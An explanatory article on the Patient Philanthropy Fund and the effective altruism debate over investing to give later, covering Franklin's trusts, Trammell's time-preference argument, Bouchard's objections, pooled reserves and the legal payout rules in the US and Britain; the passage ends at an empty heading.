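# The Patient Philanthropy Fund and the effective altruism debate over giving later

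## What the fund is and why it was set up

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a charitable fund that keeps donations invested, for decades or centuries if necessary, until its managers find an exceptional chance to protect humanity's long-term future. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their profits to charity, launched it in October 2021. The fund practices patient philanthropy, also called investing to give, in which a donor invests money meant for charity and spends it later, when it should do more good.

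The fund and most of its critics come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Its ideas influence careers as well as donations, and MacAskill notes in *When should an effective altruist donate* that thousands of people have chosen their careers at least partly because of them. Members argue in public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. Many are longtermists, meaning they regard improving the far future as a central moral priority. Founders Pledge draws on a wider circle of business founders. In October 2026 it counted over 2,300 members, who had pledged $13.6 billion and moved $2 billion to charities.

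### Franklin's bequests

Much of the idea's appeal comes from compound growth. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, 80,000 Hours gives the example of a donor who invests $1,000 in the stock market instead of giving it away. If the investment grows by 5% a year, it will be worth about $17 million after 200 years.

Benjamin Franklin made almost the same calculation in 1789, when he added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at interest to young married craftsmen. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* gives Franklin's forecast that Boston's share would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, which is a return of 5% a year. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, ending with £4,061,000.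 Franklin thus meant about three quarters of the money to be spent after the first hundred years, though supporters of patient philanthropy sometimes write that he locked up all of it for 200.

The results fell well short of the forecast. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and held up the first payout in Boston, and a dispute over who had authority to manage the money went to the state's highest court. The technical school that the money paid for did not open until 1908. In Philadelphia, the first century's proceeds helped to create a science museum, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined value of the two trusts at $6.5 million in 1991, against the $36 million Franklin had predicted, and says the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to craftsmen as he had asked. A small sum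 did survive two centuries and pay for useful things, but it also met lawsuits, disappointing growth and value drift, the gradual departure of a donor or institution from its original aims.

### The founders' reasons

In January 2020 Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, asked forum readers for input on a long-term investment fund with the working title "Legacy Fund". Hoeijmakers gave several reasons why waiting might do more good than giving immediately. Most people have some pure time preference, meaning they value a benefit less just because it comes later, and a more patient donor can profit from their impatience by investing. The economist Philip Trammell had worked out this argument. Stocks also tend to return more than safe bonds because most investors dislike large losses, and a donor whose gift is a small part of all the money going to a cause has less reason to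 worry about such losses. Finally, waiting leaves time to learn which opportunities are best.

One reader objected that the extra return on stocks compensates investors for risk rather than patience, and that safe government debt was then losing value after inflation. The objection matters less to a donor willing to hold stocks anyway, but it means impatience explains only part of the return.

Hoeijmakers also acknowledged risks in waiting. The present might be one of the most influential times in history, in which case money would do the most good if spent now. A catastrophe or a change in the law might wipe out the fund, or control of it might pass to people with worse values or less competence. Hoeijmakers still thought it more likely than not that a well-governed fund of this kind was among the best giving opportunities then known to longtermists.

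### Putting numbers on the factors

In mid-2020, Hoeijmakers tried to put a yearly figure on each factor in a longer post, "The case for investing to give later". The post addressed only whether a single donor with less than $100 million should invest for the next few years or spend this year.

Hoeijmakers assumed investment returns of 5% a year after inflation, based on global stocks since 1900, and 7% for a skilled investor. The estimated risk of losing all the money was between 0.1% and 4% a year. The lower figure came from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and the upper one from the rate at which American nonprofits close. Value drift was harder to estimate. The few available surveys suggested that about 10% of individual effective altruists drift away each year. For a committed donor who ties the money up legally, Hoeijmakers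 first assumed 0.5%, then raised it to 2% after readers called it too low. The cost of helping people seemed to be rising slowly, if at all.

The model's largest input was learning, which added 9.3% a year to the good that a dollar could do. One commenter pointed out that this was far larger than any other input, and doubted that such learning simply comes with time. Charities that hand out bed nets became cheaper and better because donors paid for nets in the early years, so a donor who waits is relying on others to give sooner.

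Together, the factors multiplied a longtermist donor's impact by about 1.01 over one year and by far more than 10 over ten years. The ten-year figure is much higher than 1.01 compounded ten times, which is only 1.1, because the rates are uncertain. Suppose the yearly multiplier is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.32, which averages 1.01, and stays the same for the whole decade. After ten years, the bad case ends near zero and the good case at about 16, for an average of 8. Most of the expected gain therefore comes from a minority of very good outcomes, which makes the estimate fragile. Reruns of the simulation gave anything from 13 to 13,000.

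Another commenter found a more serious fault, which was that the model drew values for investment growth and diminishing returns independently, even though the two are linked. If effective altruist funds grow enormously, they will have used up more of the best opportunities, so each further dollar will do less good. The simulation included implausible cases in which the funds grew enormously but each dollar remained just as useful, and those cases dominated the average.

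### The *Investing to Give* report

The full report came out in October 2020. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) imagines a donor called Mary who has $1 million and can give it away today or put it in stock index funds and give it away in ten years. The model has three factors:

impact of giving in ten years = impact of giving today × financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

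Persistence is the chance that the money survives and still goes to high-impact work. The change in cost-effectiveness compares the best opportunities Founders Pledge could find in ten years with the best it could find today. Learning raises this figure, and competition from other funders lowers it. The researchers based their estimates mostly on historical data and a survey of experts, and ran the comparison for three kinds of donor.

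| Donor's aim | Average impact of waiting ten years (giving now = 1) | Chance that waiting does more good |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting the long-term future | 9 | 70% |
| Reducing animal suffering in the near term | 4.2 | 60% |
| Benefiting people alive today | 2.1 | 50% |

Waiting wins in 70% of the longtermist cases because stock markets usually rise over a decade, roughly doubling an investor's money before inflation. The ninefold average comes mainly from learning, since many of the experts saw a meaningful chance that a decade of research would turn up opportunities more than ten times as good. The researchers' 90% range, from 0.1 to nearly 40, shows how much the average depends on that possibility.

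Learning also explains why the case was strongest for longtermists. Development economists had studied ways to help the world's poor for decades, so ten more years of research would probably add less. Research on how to help the far future had barely begun. For animals, the researchers thought many current giving opportunities were like investments, because they build up money or people for later work. Mary's choice excluded such opportunities by design. Founders Pledge accepted that they could match or beat financial investment, so the case for a fund is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

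The experts were not unanimous, and the researchers warned of weaknesses in the survey's method and sample. They recommended waiting as part of a donor's giving but did not claim that it is better than giving now. Their argument from option value is stronger because it does not depend on the ninefold figure. Donors cannot take back money they have given, but money they invest is still available to fund a rare opportunity later.

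This evidence supports a shorter wait than the fund that grew out of it allows. The model covers ten years in a very young field, and the researchers say that a donor should consider giving once learning slows down. It offers good reason to wait a while in 2020 but much less reason to wait until 2120. A fund willing to wait that long has to rely on compound returns and the hope of exceptional opportunities.

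### Launch and rules

The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened to the public on 27 October 2021, already holding $1 million (Hoeijmakers, 2021, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). Its founding donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and several other technology entrepreneurs (Founders Pledge, *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*). Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the fund had a goal of $100 million and that Trammell thought it would do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding.

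The fund is legally a special trust inside the British arm of Founders Pledge, which pays its running costs. A five-person committee that includes Trammell and Hoeijmakers makes the grant decisions. The fund invests its money in a Vanguard global stock index fund. Each year the committee makes small grants worth less than 1% of the assets, to build experience and a track record for when a large grant is needed.

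When the fund reaches $10 million, its managers will widen the investment strategy. Hoeijmakers explained at the launch that a fund of about that size can begin to buy stakes in private companies. At $100 million, the fund will become an independent charity, because by then it could cover its own costs and would be too large a responsibility for the board of Founders Pledge. It can also become independent after ten years, in October 2031, but only if it holds at least $10 million.

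### Size and grants so far

The fund held $3,249,320 on 22 November 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. Two years earlier it held about $2.58 million, of which $1.97 million came from donors and the rest from market gains, according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). In that report, Founders Pledge hoped to reach $10 million "within the next couple of years", but two years later the fund held about a third of that amount.

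Investment growth alone will not bring the fund to $10 million by its ten-year mark in October 2031. At 7% a year, the long-run American stock return that Founders Pledge uses in its own illustrations, the present balance would reach roughly $4.5 million by that date and pass $10 million in about 2043. Without new donations, the fund would have to grow by more than 25% a year to reach $10 million on time. Whether it becomes independent on schedule therefore depends on donors, and it is now less visible to some of them because Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page no longer includes it among its recommendations. That change reflects a new rule about which evaluators Giving What We Can relies on, not a judgement of the fund.

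The fund has given away very little, by design. Founders Pledge lists three grants totaling $9,993: $2,000 in 2023 for work on existential risks, $2,600 in 2024 for British policy on risks from AI and biotechnology, and $5,393 in 2025 to METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do.

That list omits an earlier grant of $2,000, made in 2022. It paid for an analysis of what would happen to nuclear security work after the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder, left the field. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* describes responding to such a departure as one possible use of the fund. The analysis put the shortfall at about $5 million a year, more than the fund has held at any time since, so the fund could not yet cover it for even one year.

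### Where the argument took place

The launch drew congratulations and little dispute. Forum readers asked how Founders Pledge had chosen the growth targets, whether it would publish the balance, and whether donors in more countries could claim tax deductions for their gifts. The substantive arguments appeared under the 2020 posts and in separate threads about giving later in general. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, for example, asks why a donor should invest on behalf of poor people who could invest the money themselves. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* questions whether the case for waiting applies to longtermists as easily as its supporters assume.

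The oldest dispute about giving later is whether investments grow faster than the cost of doing good. Even if they do, a separate fund may not be needed, since large effective altruist donors already keep most of their money invested. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might make saved money worthless or unusually valuable, depending on when it arrives and what money can still buy then.

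## Whether investment returns beat the rising cost of doing good

A donor who waits a year earns a year's investment return but may face a higher price for doing good. Waiting does more good if

investment return − yearly risk of losing the money > yearly growth in the cost of impact

where the cost of impact is the price of one unit of good, such as one life saved. Suppose stocks return 5% a year after inflation, the donor runs a 1% yearly risk of losing everything, and the price of saving a life rises by 3%. Each year of waiting then adds about 1% to the number of lives saved, which comes to 2.7 times as many after a century. If the price rises by 6% instead, the donor loses about 2% a year and ends the century saving less than a seventh as many.

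*A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a forum post, compares investment returns with the rising cost of doing good through cash gifts to the poor. Its author assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, so the cost of doing the same amount of good rises as fast as the recipients' incomes. Income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while global stocks returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years. If both rates lasted another century and the money survived, a small gift invested now would do about twelve times as much good at the end of the century as it would if given today.

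Donors have better options than cash, but those may run out. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once made this point with examples from the 1960s, when childhood vaccines and iodized salt were great bargains. Most of the children and regions that were easy to reach now have them. The write-up of the simple model cites evidence on the other side. GiveWell rated three charities at 5 to 10 times as effective as cash in 2015, and seven at 5 to 15 times in 2018. Researchers find new bargains as old ones run out, and three years of ratings cannot show which effect will be larger over a century.

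The author also admits that no comparable finding exists for the cost of reducing existential risk. Donors can therefore use real figures to apply the test to global poverty, but they have to rely on theory for the longtermist causes that the Patient Philanthropy Fund serves.

### Trammell's argument from impatience

The theory comes mainly from Philip Trammell, whose research motivated the fund's creation, according to Forethought's profile *Philip Trammell*. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference"), Trammell (2018) argued that returns should usually exceed the rise in the cost of doing good because most people are impatient. Many people also show imperfect intergenerational altruism, meaning they care less about their descendants than about themselves and so save less for them than an impartial observer would. Because people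 are reluctant to save, anyone who wants their savings has to offer a higher return, and an impartial donor can earn that return for the people the money will help.

The Ramsey rule, a standard equation in the literature on discounting that the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys, shows how large the gain is:

r = δ + ηg

In the formula r = δ + ηg, r is the rate of return, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of incomes, and η measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1%, η is 1 and incomes grow by 2%, the return is 3%. A donor who waits a year has 3% more money, but each dollar does 2% less good because the recipients are richer, so the donor does 1% more good overall. In general, the money grows at r while the benefit of each dollar falls at ηg, which leaves a gain of δ a year. At 1%, a century of waiting multiplies the good done by about 2.7. Trammell's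 illustration used a 7% return and 2% pure time preference, which would give a sevenfold gain over the same period.

Trammell thought the argument was most likely to fail at its first premise, that people are impatient. One reader had asked why financial advisers ask clients about risk but never about impatience. Trammell acknowledged research suggesting that apparent impatience is often just uncertainty about whether a future payoff will arrive. But he cited evidence that impatience explains more of the variation in retirement saving than attitudes to risk do, and on balance he thought impatience was real.

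The moral premise is open to dispute too. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, has examined whether people may give less weight to distant generations because they are more distant kin. He answers some objections to this view but finds apparent limits to it. Trammell accepts that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if morality permits such discounting.

The Ramsey rule describes the people whose saving sets the interest rate, who are mostly much richer than the people a donor wants to help. The two growth terms cancel only if both groups' incomes grow equally fast. If investors' incomes grow by 2% a year and poor households' by 4%, the 1% yearly gain in the example above becomes a 1% loss.

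Trammell argues that the cost of doing good cannot rise faster than investment returns forever. A donor can always give money to ordinary investors, and the cost of helping them rises only at ηg. The cheapest way of doing good can never cost more than helping these investors, so its cost cannot rise faster than ηg indefinitely. The argument is correct, but this limit may take a very long time to matter. Suppose a dollar does a hundred times as much good for a very poor person as for an ordinary investor, and that poverty then disappears. A donor who waited would need a hundredfold gain from other people's impatience to break even, which takes about 230 years if that impatience adds 2% a year to returns and about 460 years if it adds 1%.

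Over such periods, the risk of losing the money is crucial. Markets compensate investors for risks they all share, but not for the risk that one particular foundation fails. If that risk is 1% a year, well inside the range Hoeijmakers estimated, it cancels a 1% annual gain from other investors' impatience.

Trammell treats the risk of human extinction differently, because everyone shares it. In the comments under Pablo's post *Phil Trammell* (2020), he argued that an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction should raise interest rates by about 1%, which roughly compensates a donor who waits. A reader, AslanP, objected that at this rate humanity would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. Trammell replied that higher rates still compensate donors, but only those who spend on something other than preventing extinction or who can reduce the risk only for a while. A donor who could lower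 it permanently may have good reason to spend early, an exception that matters a great deal for a longtermist fund.

### When other donors are impatient

Donors rarely fund a cause alone, and Trammell went on to study what happens when donors with different levels of patience support the same one. The impatient donors spend heavily in the early years. A patient donor will think those years have too much money and the later ones too little, so the patient donor's next dollar does more good later. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021), patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later.

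Impatient donors gain from this arrangement because they can spend freely now and leave later funding to the patient donor. Even so, the patient donor does much better by waiting than by copying them, and the relative advantage of waiting grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the total budget shrinks. Trammell's earlier report, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), found that such a donor often does best by investing everything until rich enough to subsidize the impatient donors' later spending, and concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

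AslanP asked whether this reasoning could ever justify spending, since the same argument for waiting would apply again in 200 years. Trammell answered that the wait ends if the fund grows large enough. As a patient donor comes to provide a large share of a cause's money, each further dollar does less good, and eventually the gain from further growth only just balances the risk of loss. Trammell estimated that if a patient and an impatient donor started out equally rich and nobody else funded their cause, the patient one should begin spending after about fifty years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait perhaps a thousand years, and would probably lose the money first. Trammell still considered waiting the best policy on average, because the rare success would be so large.

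80,000 Hours reported that Trammell did not think the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020 was likely to be the right moment for patient donors to spend more. Most of the harm would fall within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay to reduce it. By this reasoning, patient donors should save their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they can pay for much better preparation.

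All of this depends on other donors being less patient than the one who waits. A small patient donor gains a lot in a field where everyone else spends quickly, but much less where the main funders are already saving.

### Whether recipients should hold the money

Yarrow Bouchard challenged the whole approach in December 2025 in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. The first argument compares two ways a donor could give $10 billion to poor people. The donor could give it now through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, and the recipients could put it in a global stock index fund. At 7% a year, they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. The donor could instead hold the same index fund for a century and then hand over the same amount. The recipients gain nothing from the delay, and they lose control of the money in the meantime.

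In practice, poor people would spend much of the money on food, medicine and housing. Bouchard thinks this strengthens the argument, since it suggests they have more valuable uses for the money than buying stocks. To test the argument, Bouchard asks whether poor people would want a foundation to take half their wealth and invest it for them for twenty years.

Trammell had already replied to this example in an earlier exchange, saying that the first arrangement isn't available in practice because recipients would save too little. In a comment on the post, he added that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would like. They disagree because Bouchard defers to the people alive now, while Trammell also counts descendants, who cannot yet express a preference and whose ancestors may give them too little weight.

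A commenter called groundsloth argued that if the people whom money would help most are the poor of 2126, nobody can give them cash now, because most of them do not exist yet. Money given to their grandparents would reach them only after two generations had spent part of it, and nobody knows today which families will be poorest by then. Bouchard called it paternalistic to withhold money on the grounds that the recipients would spend it.

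Another commenter, David T, argued that poor households can often invest better than a foundation can. Trials of cash transfers suggested that a durable tin roof returns at least 19% a year, because the family no longer has to replace its roof every two years. Groundsloth replied that such gains compound across generations at far below market rates, because children in poor countries inherit only part of their parents' income advantage. David T answered that children inherit more of that advantage in poor countries than in rich ones, and that a growing family spreads it to more people.

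The 19% return on a roof is good evidence against waiting a short time to give, since a family that needs a roof can earn a higher return from it than from the stock market for as long as it lasts. It is much weaker evidence about waiting a century, because a household needs only one roof and cannot keep reinvesting the savings at 19%.

Bouchard's first argument is also weak against the fund itself, because future generations cannot hold its money themselves. Jason, another commenter, noted that the argument fails for any cause whose beneficiaries could not use cash, such as rescuing dogs from shelters.

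### The price of a life in 2126

In a second argument, Bouchard estimates how much the cost of saving a life could rise. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion given today would save at least 1,818,000 lives. Bouchard then supposes that within a century the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, and that saving a life there costs $7.5 million, Bouchard's figure for the United States today. The $8.68 trillion available in 2126 would then save 1,157,000 lives, or 36% fewer.

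The cost of saving a life would have to rise by about 7.5% a year to go from $5,500 to $7.5 million in a hundred years. Bouchard compares this with a 7% investment return, so the result depends entirely on a gap of half a percentage point. At that return, waiting would save more lives if saving a life in 2126 cost less than about $4.8 million.

It probably would cost less, because $7.5 million resembles the values that American regulators put on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Those values measure what people are willing to pay, and a donor could find much cheaper ways to save a life in a rich country. Britain's health service, for instance, has long judged most new treatments against a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life. For someone with forty healthy years ahead, even the upper figure comes to about $1.5 million.

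But Bouchard's 7% return is also high, which favors waiting. The $7.5 million is in today's money, so the return should be net of inflation, and the long-run real return on global stocks is closer to 5.2%. The table shows how many lives the invested $10 billion would save in 2126 under each combination, compared with 1,818,000 if the donor gives now.

| Yearly return after inflation | At $7.5 million per life | At $1.5 million per life |
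|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,157,000 | 5,785,000 |
| 5.2% | 212,000 | 1,060,000 |

With both corrections, giving now is still better than giving later, by a margin similar to Bouchard's, so the conclusion holds if the poorest countries do catch up with today's America.

Investment returns may not outpace the cost of saving a life, and Bouchard acknowledges that the comparison is very sensitive to growth in poor countries, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. If the cost rose only as fast as the incomes of the poorest tenth have risen lately, it would reach about $73,000 in 2126, and waiting would save twelve times as many lives as giving now, even at a 5.2% return. Groundsloth expects bad governance to keep some large region poor, but David T points out that even Burkina Faso, a poor country with a long history of conflict, has grown as fast as American stocks for extended periods.

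Trammell says his theory is compatible with Bouchard's result. The theory implies that giving at some later date is probably better than giving today, but that date is not necessarily 2126. If catch-up growth within a century were nearly certain, he would consider the case for waiting exactly 100 years ambiguous and expect a longer wait to be better. This position is consistent but hard to test, and each added century raises the chance that the money will be lost.

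### Starting growth now or in a century

If growth in poor countries matters this much, perhaps donors should pay to start it as soon as possible. Trammell addressed a claim that triggering growth today is at least 1,000 times better than triggering it in a hundred years. He imagined a country that will stagnate for 200 years unless someone intervenes. Its people together enjoy 1 unit of welfare a year, and catch-up growth would immediately raise this to 2.

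Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting that growth. If the donor invests the money at 7% for a century instead, it becomes $868 million, and Trammell supposes that this has a 4% chance of success, after allowing for the risk of losing it. The expected gains are:

- **Spending now:** 1% × 1 extra unit a year × 200 years = 2 units
- **Spending in a century:** 4% × 1 extra unit a year × 100 years = 4 units

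Waiting does twice as much good here, even though it leaves the country poor for another century. This result depends on how long the stagnation would last. If the country would start growing by itself after T years, spending now does 0.01 × T units of good and waiting does 0.04 × (T − 100). Waiting does more good only if T is more than about 133 years. If T is 120 years, for example, spending now does 1.2 units of good and waiting does 0.8.

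The example refutes the claim that delay must be a thousand times worse, but Trammell made up the 1% and 4% to illustrate the logic, so it can't show that waiting is better in any real country. If the larger sum only doubled the chance of success, the stagnation would have to last more than 200 years for waiting to be better. Trammell thinks a country that has not caught up in 100 years has a decent chance of still being poor in 200. Bouchard generally distrusts arguments that depend on numbers nobody can measure. That complaint is fair here, but it also applies to the cost of saving a life in 2126.

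Trammell also limits the claim to marginal money, meaning the next dollar a donor adds to what others already give. He does not think the world should stop spending on global health, which answers Bouchard's question about whether the Against Malaria Foundation should stop handing out bed nets and buy an index fund. Bouchard replies that nobody knows the right level of spending, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the current level were exactly right. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on the current level being right, because if impatient people control most of the money, current spending will be too high from a patient donor's point of view, and extra money should wait until patient donors provide a large share of the funding.

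### Spending that is itself an investment

The comparison so far has been between stocks and help that people use up soon after they get it, but some gifts produce their benefits much later. In 2018, Trammell added a note that his argument does not cover one important gift of this kind, research funding. He agreed with a reader that paying for research into which causes matter most might well beat waiting.

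The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* that a patient donor can spend money today on things that leave future generations better able to look after themselves, such as fairer voting systems, less corruption, or wider acceptance of longtermist ideas. He thought that someone fully committed to patience who controlled all of effective altruism's spending would probably cut the current amount, but would keep funding the best opportunities.

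Such spending has to help the future more than the same money would after years in the stock market. Spending on a young movement may do so for a time, but early efforts can also fade. Jason describes a donor with $1 million for a cause that almost nobody else supports. If the donor spends it all on starting a research field, the organizations may close and the researchers may leave when the money runs out. If the donor instead invests the money at 7% for fifty years, it would grow to about $29 million, perhaps enough to keep the field alive until others join. Bouchard calls it free-riding to wait while others do the early work. Jason answers that a lack of money is not always what holds a cause back, and that an activist for LGBT rights in 1900 could have made very little progress however much they spent.

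Waiting also keeps options open, as Founders Pledge argued in 2020. That flexibility is worth most to donors who are unsure which causes matter, provided they can move quickly when a good opportunity arises. Cotton-Barratt warns that donors who lock money away could miss superb opportunities in the coming century that need cash at short notice.

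## Whether a separate fund is needed to hold the money

A donor can accept that some money should wait and still doubt that it belongs in a pooled fund run by a committee. Founders Pledge argues for pooling mostly by pointing to emergencies, and it calls the Patient Philanthropy Fund an emergency fund for humanity. According to Vox's *A charity that won't pay out for centuries?* (2021), Trammell hopes the fund can meet a sharp rise in need, which might come from a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 or a war between great powers. The emergency could also be a fall in other funding, such as the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security, which Trammell said had roughly halved philanthropic money for the field.

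Founders Pledge also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which makes grants continually. *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* describes how both might respond to a pandemic. The active fund's grantmaking would show which organizations mattered most, and the patient fund could then direct its reserves to them. Founders Pledge suggests that responding to some future crisis might take hundreds of millions of dollars at once. If it grew 7% a year with no new donations, the patient fund would reach $100 million in about 2077.

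Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*, called the fund superfluous because foundation endowments and similar accounts already hold trillions of dollars. In Rojc's view, the usual problem in a disaster is a lack of will to spend that money. Rojc would prefer a fund that picks one threat in advance, learns the field and supports researchers' careers in it.

### Whether a small reserve adds anything

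Tristan Cook, who has studied how quickly funders should spend on AI risk, separates two positions that people call patient philanthropy. One is that effective altruists already spend at about the right rate and need a safe place to keep the rest. The other is that they spend too fast and should save more. Cook would use the name only for the second, because large funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) already save whatever they don't spend each year.

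Even if the community should save more, a small reserve may add little. Suppose a large funder pays for anything that does at least 5 units of good per dollar, while a patient fund waits for at least 10. The large funder would pay for an opportunity worth 12 anyway, so if the patient fund pays instead, it only frees the large funder's money for something worth about 5. By Cook's argument, the reserve matters only if the exceptional opportunity comes after the large funder has run out of money.

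Some large funders plan to spend all their money. The Gates Foundation intends to spend $200 billion over 20 years and then close, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Funders Announce Long-Term Support as Federal Cuts Deepen*. Cook's argument also assumes that the large funder notices the opportunity, shares the small fund's values and can fund it in full. Extra savings would help in a crisis that could usefully absorb more money than the large funder has.

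Cook suggests that donors who disagree about timing could trade. Suppose Alice wants more spending now and Bob wants less. For a few years, Bob gives his yearly savings to charities that Alice chooses. Alice then puts her yearly donation toward whatever Bob prefers, which could be an investment. If Bob gives $10,000 a year for five years and could have earned 5% on it, Alice would have to give about $12,800 a year for the next five years for Bob to break even. She should accept if she thinks money does much more good now than it will in five years. The trade needs no fund, but Bob has to trust Alice to keep her promise after he has given his share.

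### What donors and foundations can do without it

Bouchard objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that donors can invest their own money until an emergency comes. Some donors already do something similar. Tyler Kolota, a commenter, described giving $1,000 a year, investing another $4,000, and donating the accumulated shares every four to seven years, which also saves tax.

Jason called this "patient philanthropy lite" and pointed out that such donors never irrevocably commit the money to charity, but was unsure how much that mattered. The surveys Hoeijmakers used suggest it matters a lot, because if 10% of individual effective altruists drift away each year, only about a third remain after ten years.

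American donors can get the same commitment from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. They cannot take the money back, but they can change their minds about where it goes. A committee bound by written purposes protects better against one donor changing their mind, though the committee's own views may drift.

Bouchard also argues that active foundations can redirect their spending in an emergency. Jason doubts they would do so quickly, because large foundations tend to become bloated and rigid, but concedes that this is also a reason to distrust a fund meant to last for centuries. Jason is unsure whether a cause that suddenly needed ten or a hundred times its usual funding would get it.

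Recent crises give some support to both sides. American philanthropies put $3.6 billion into pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Federal Public Health Funding May Soon Evaporate. Here's How Philanthropy Should Prepare*. Several emergency funds appeared when the United States cut foreign aid in 2025, according to Devex's *Philanthropic initiative launches long-term fund to replace USAID stopgap*. Founders Pledge ran one of these, separately from the patient fund, and closed it that August. The MacArthur Foundation raised its yearly payout from 5% to 6.5% of its assets in response to the Trump administration's actions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Opens the Vault*.

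Donors can therefore raise money after a crisis begins, without a dedicated reserve. But MacArthur's increase was about 30%, far short of the tenfold rise Jason had in mind, and everyone could see these crises. A reserve is more likely to be useful when a problem gets little attention, such as when a major funder leaves a small field.

### Waiting for the right moment

Bouchard's complaint about free-riding applies to any patient donor, with or without a fund. Bouchard imagines a donor who waits for holograms to get cheaper before giving them to disadvantaged children. The donor's results will look better, but only because someone else paid for the research. Jason replies that the research would mostly benefit hologram companies and better-off customers, who would not repay the donor by sending holograms to poor children. Bouchard answers that donors rarely know what others will fund, and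 that anyone with significant money can influence those decisions.

Jason's reply is convincing where something other than money holds a cause back, as with the activist for LGBT rights in 1900. Jason's other example is a donor who invests $1 million for fifty years, until it can sustain a neglected research field. This example also supports pooling, since thirty donors with $1 million each could start the field now. Jason's donor has to wait because few others care about the cause.

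Donors who wait for the right moment also need to be free to choose when to spend. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pay It Forward Fund Sends Wrong Message to Donors* describes a community fund that will give away 80% of its money every fifty years and reinvest the rest. Its organizers say that a similar fund started in the 1930s could have helped fight AIDS in the 1980s. That example fits a fifty-year schedule, but most crises would not. The Patient Philanthropy Fund has no fixed spending date, which suits an emergency reserve better, although its managers have to recognize the emergency when it comes.

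### What the law allows

Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. This is wrong for the United States and Britain, though both restrict some forms of patient philanthropy. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* attributes a narrower claim to Thorstad, that some 19th-century governments restricted foundations for not being democratically accountable.

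Private foundations in the United States face the strictest of the American and British rules and must spend about 5% of their assets each year. Mintz and Hagle, writing for the MacArthur Foundation, note that crises regularly lead to calls for foundations to spend more than this. Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026) reports that the 2025 tax law left the requirement unchanged. Donor-advised funds have no yearly requirement, which is one reason Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls them a scandal.

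English law generally prevents people from controlling property long after their death, but charities can last indefinitely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead Billionaires Whose Foundations Are Thriving Today Can Thank Henry VIII* cites the Rockefeller, Ford and Carnegie foundations as examples of how long charities can keep their money under the legal tradition America inherited.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a British trust, and Britain sets no minimum yearly payout. However, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, which covers England and Wales, usually stops charitable trusts from adding income to their capital for more than 21 years. The limit covers dividends but not increases in share prices. If it applies to the fund, which first invested in February 2022, the fund will have to start spending its dividends in about 2043.

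The table shows what $1 would become after a century under each set of rules if investments return 5.2% a year after inflation, including 2% from dividends.

| Where the money sits | What it must spend | Value of $1 after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US private foundation | About 5% of assets a year | About $1 |
| US donor-advised fund | Nothing | $159 |
| English charitable trust | Dividends, after 21 years | $35 |

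Patient philanthropy is therefore legal in both countries, but an American private foundation can hardly grow by investing alone, and an English trust may grow much more slowly than in the simple compound-interest examples.

Governments could also tighten these rules. Bouchard thinks they would almost certainly ban patient foundations that tried to accumulate as much wealth as those examples imply, and that without a ban, such foundations would almost certainly contribute to oligarchy or authoritarian rule. Bouchard acknowledges that these are guesses. Jason would support limits on everyone similar to those on American private foundations, but sees no reason for one donor to limit its savings alone while others, such as the Mormon church, build up their reserves.

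The fund itself is too small to pose this danger. Even at 7% a year for a century, its present balance would grow to about $2.8 billion, less than a fifth of the $16 billion that the top 50 American donors gave in 2024. The worry about power is more serious if many very rich donors do the same.

### Whether such a fund would last

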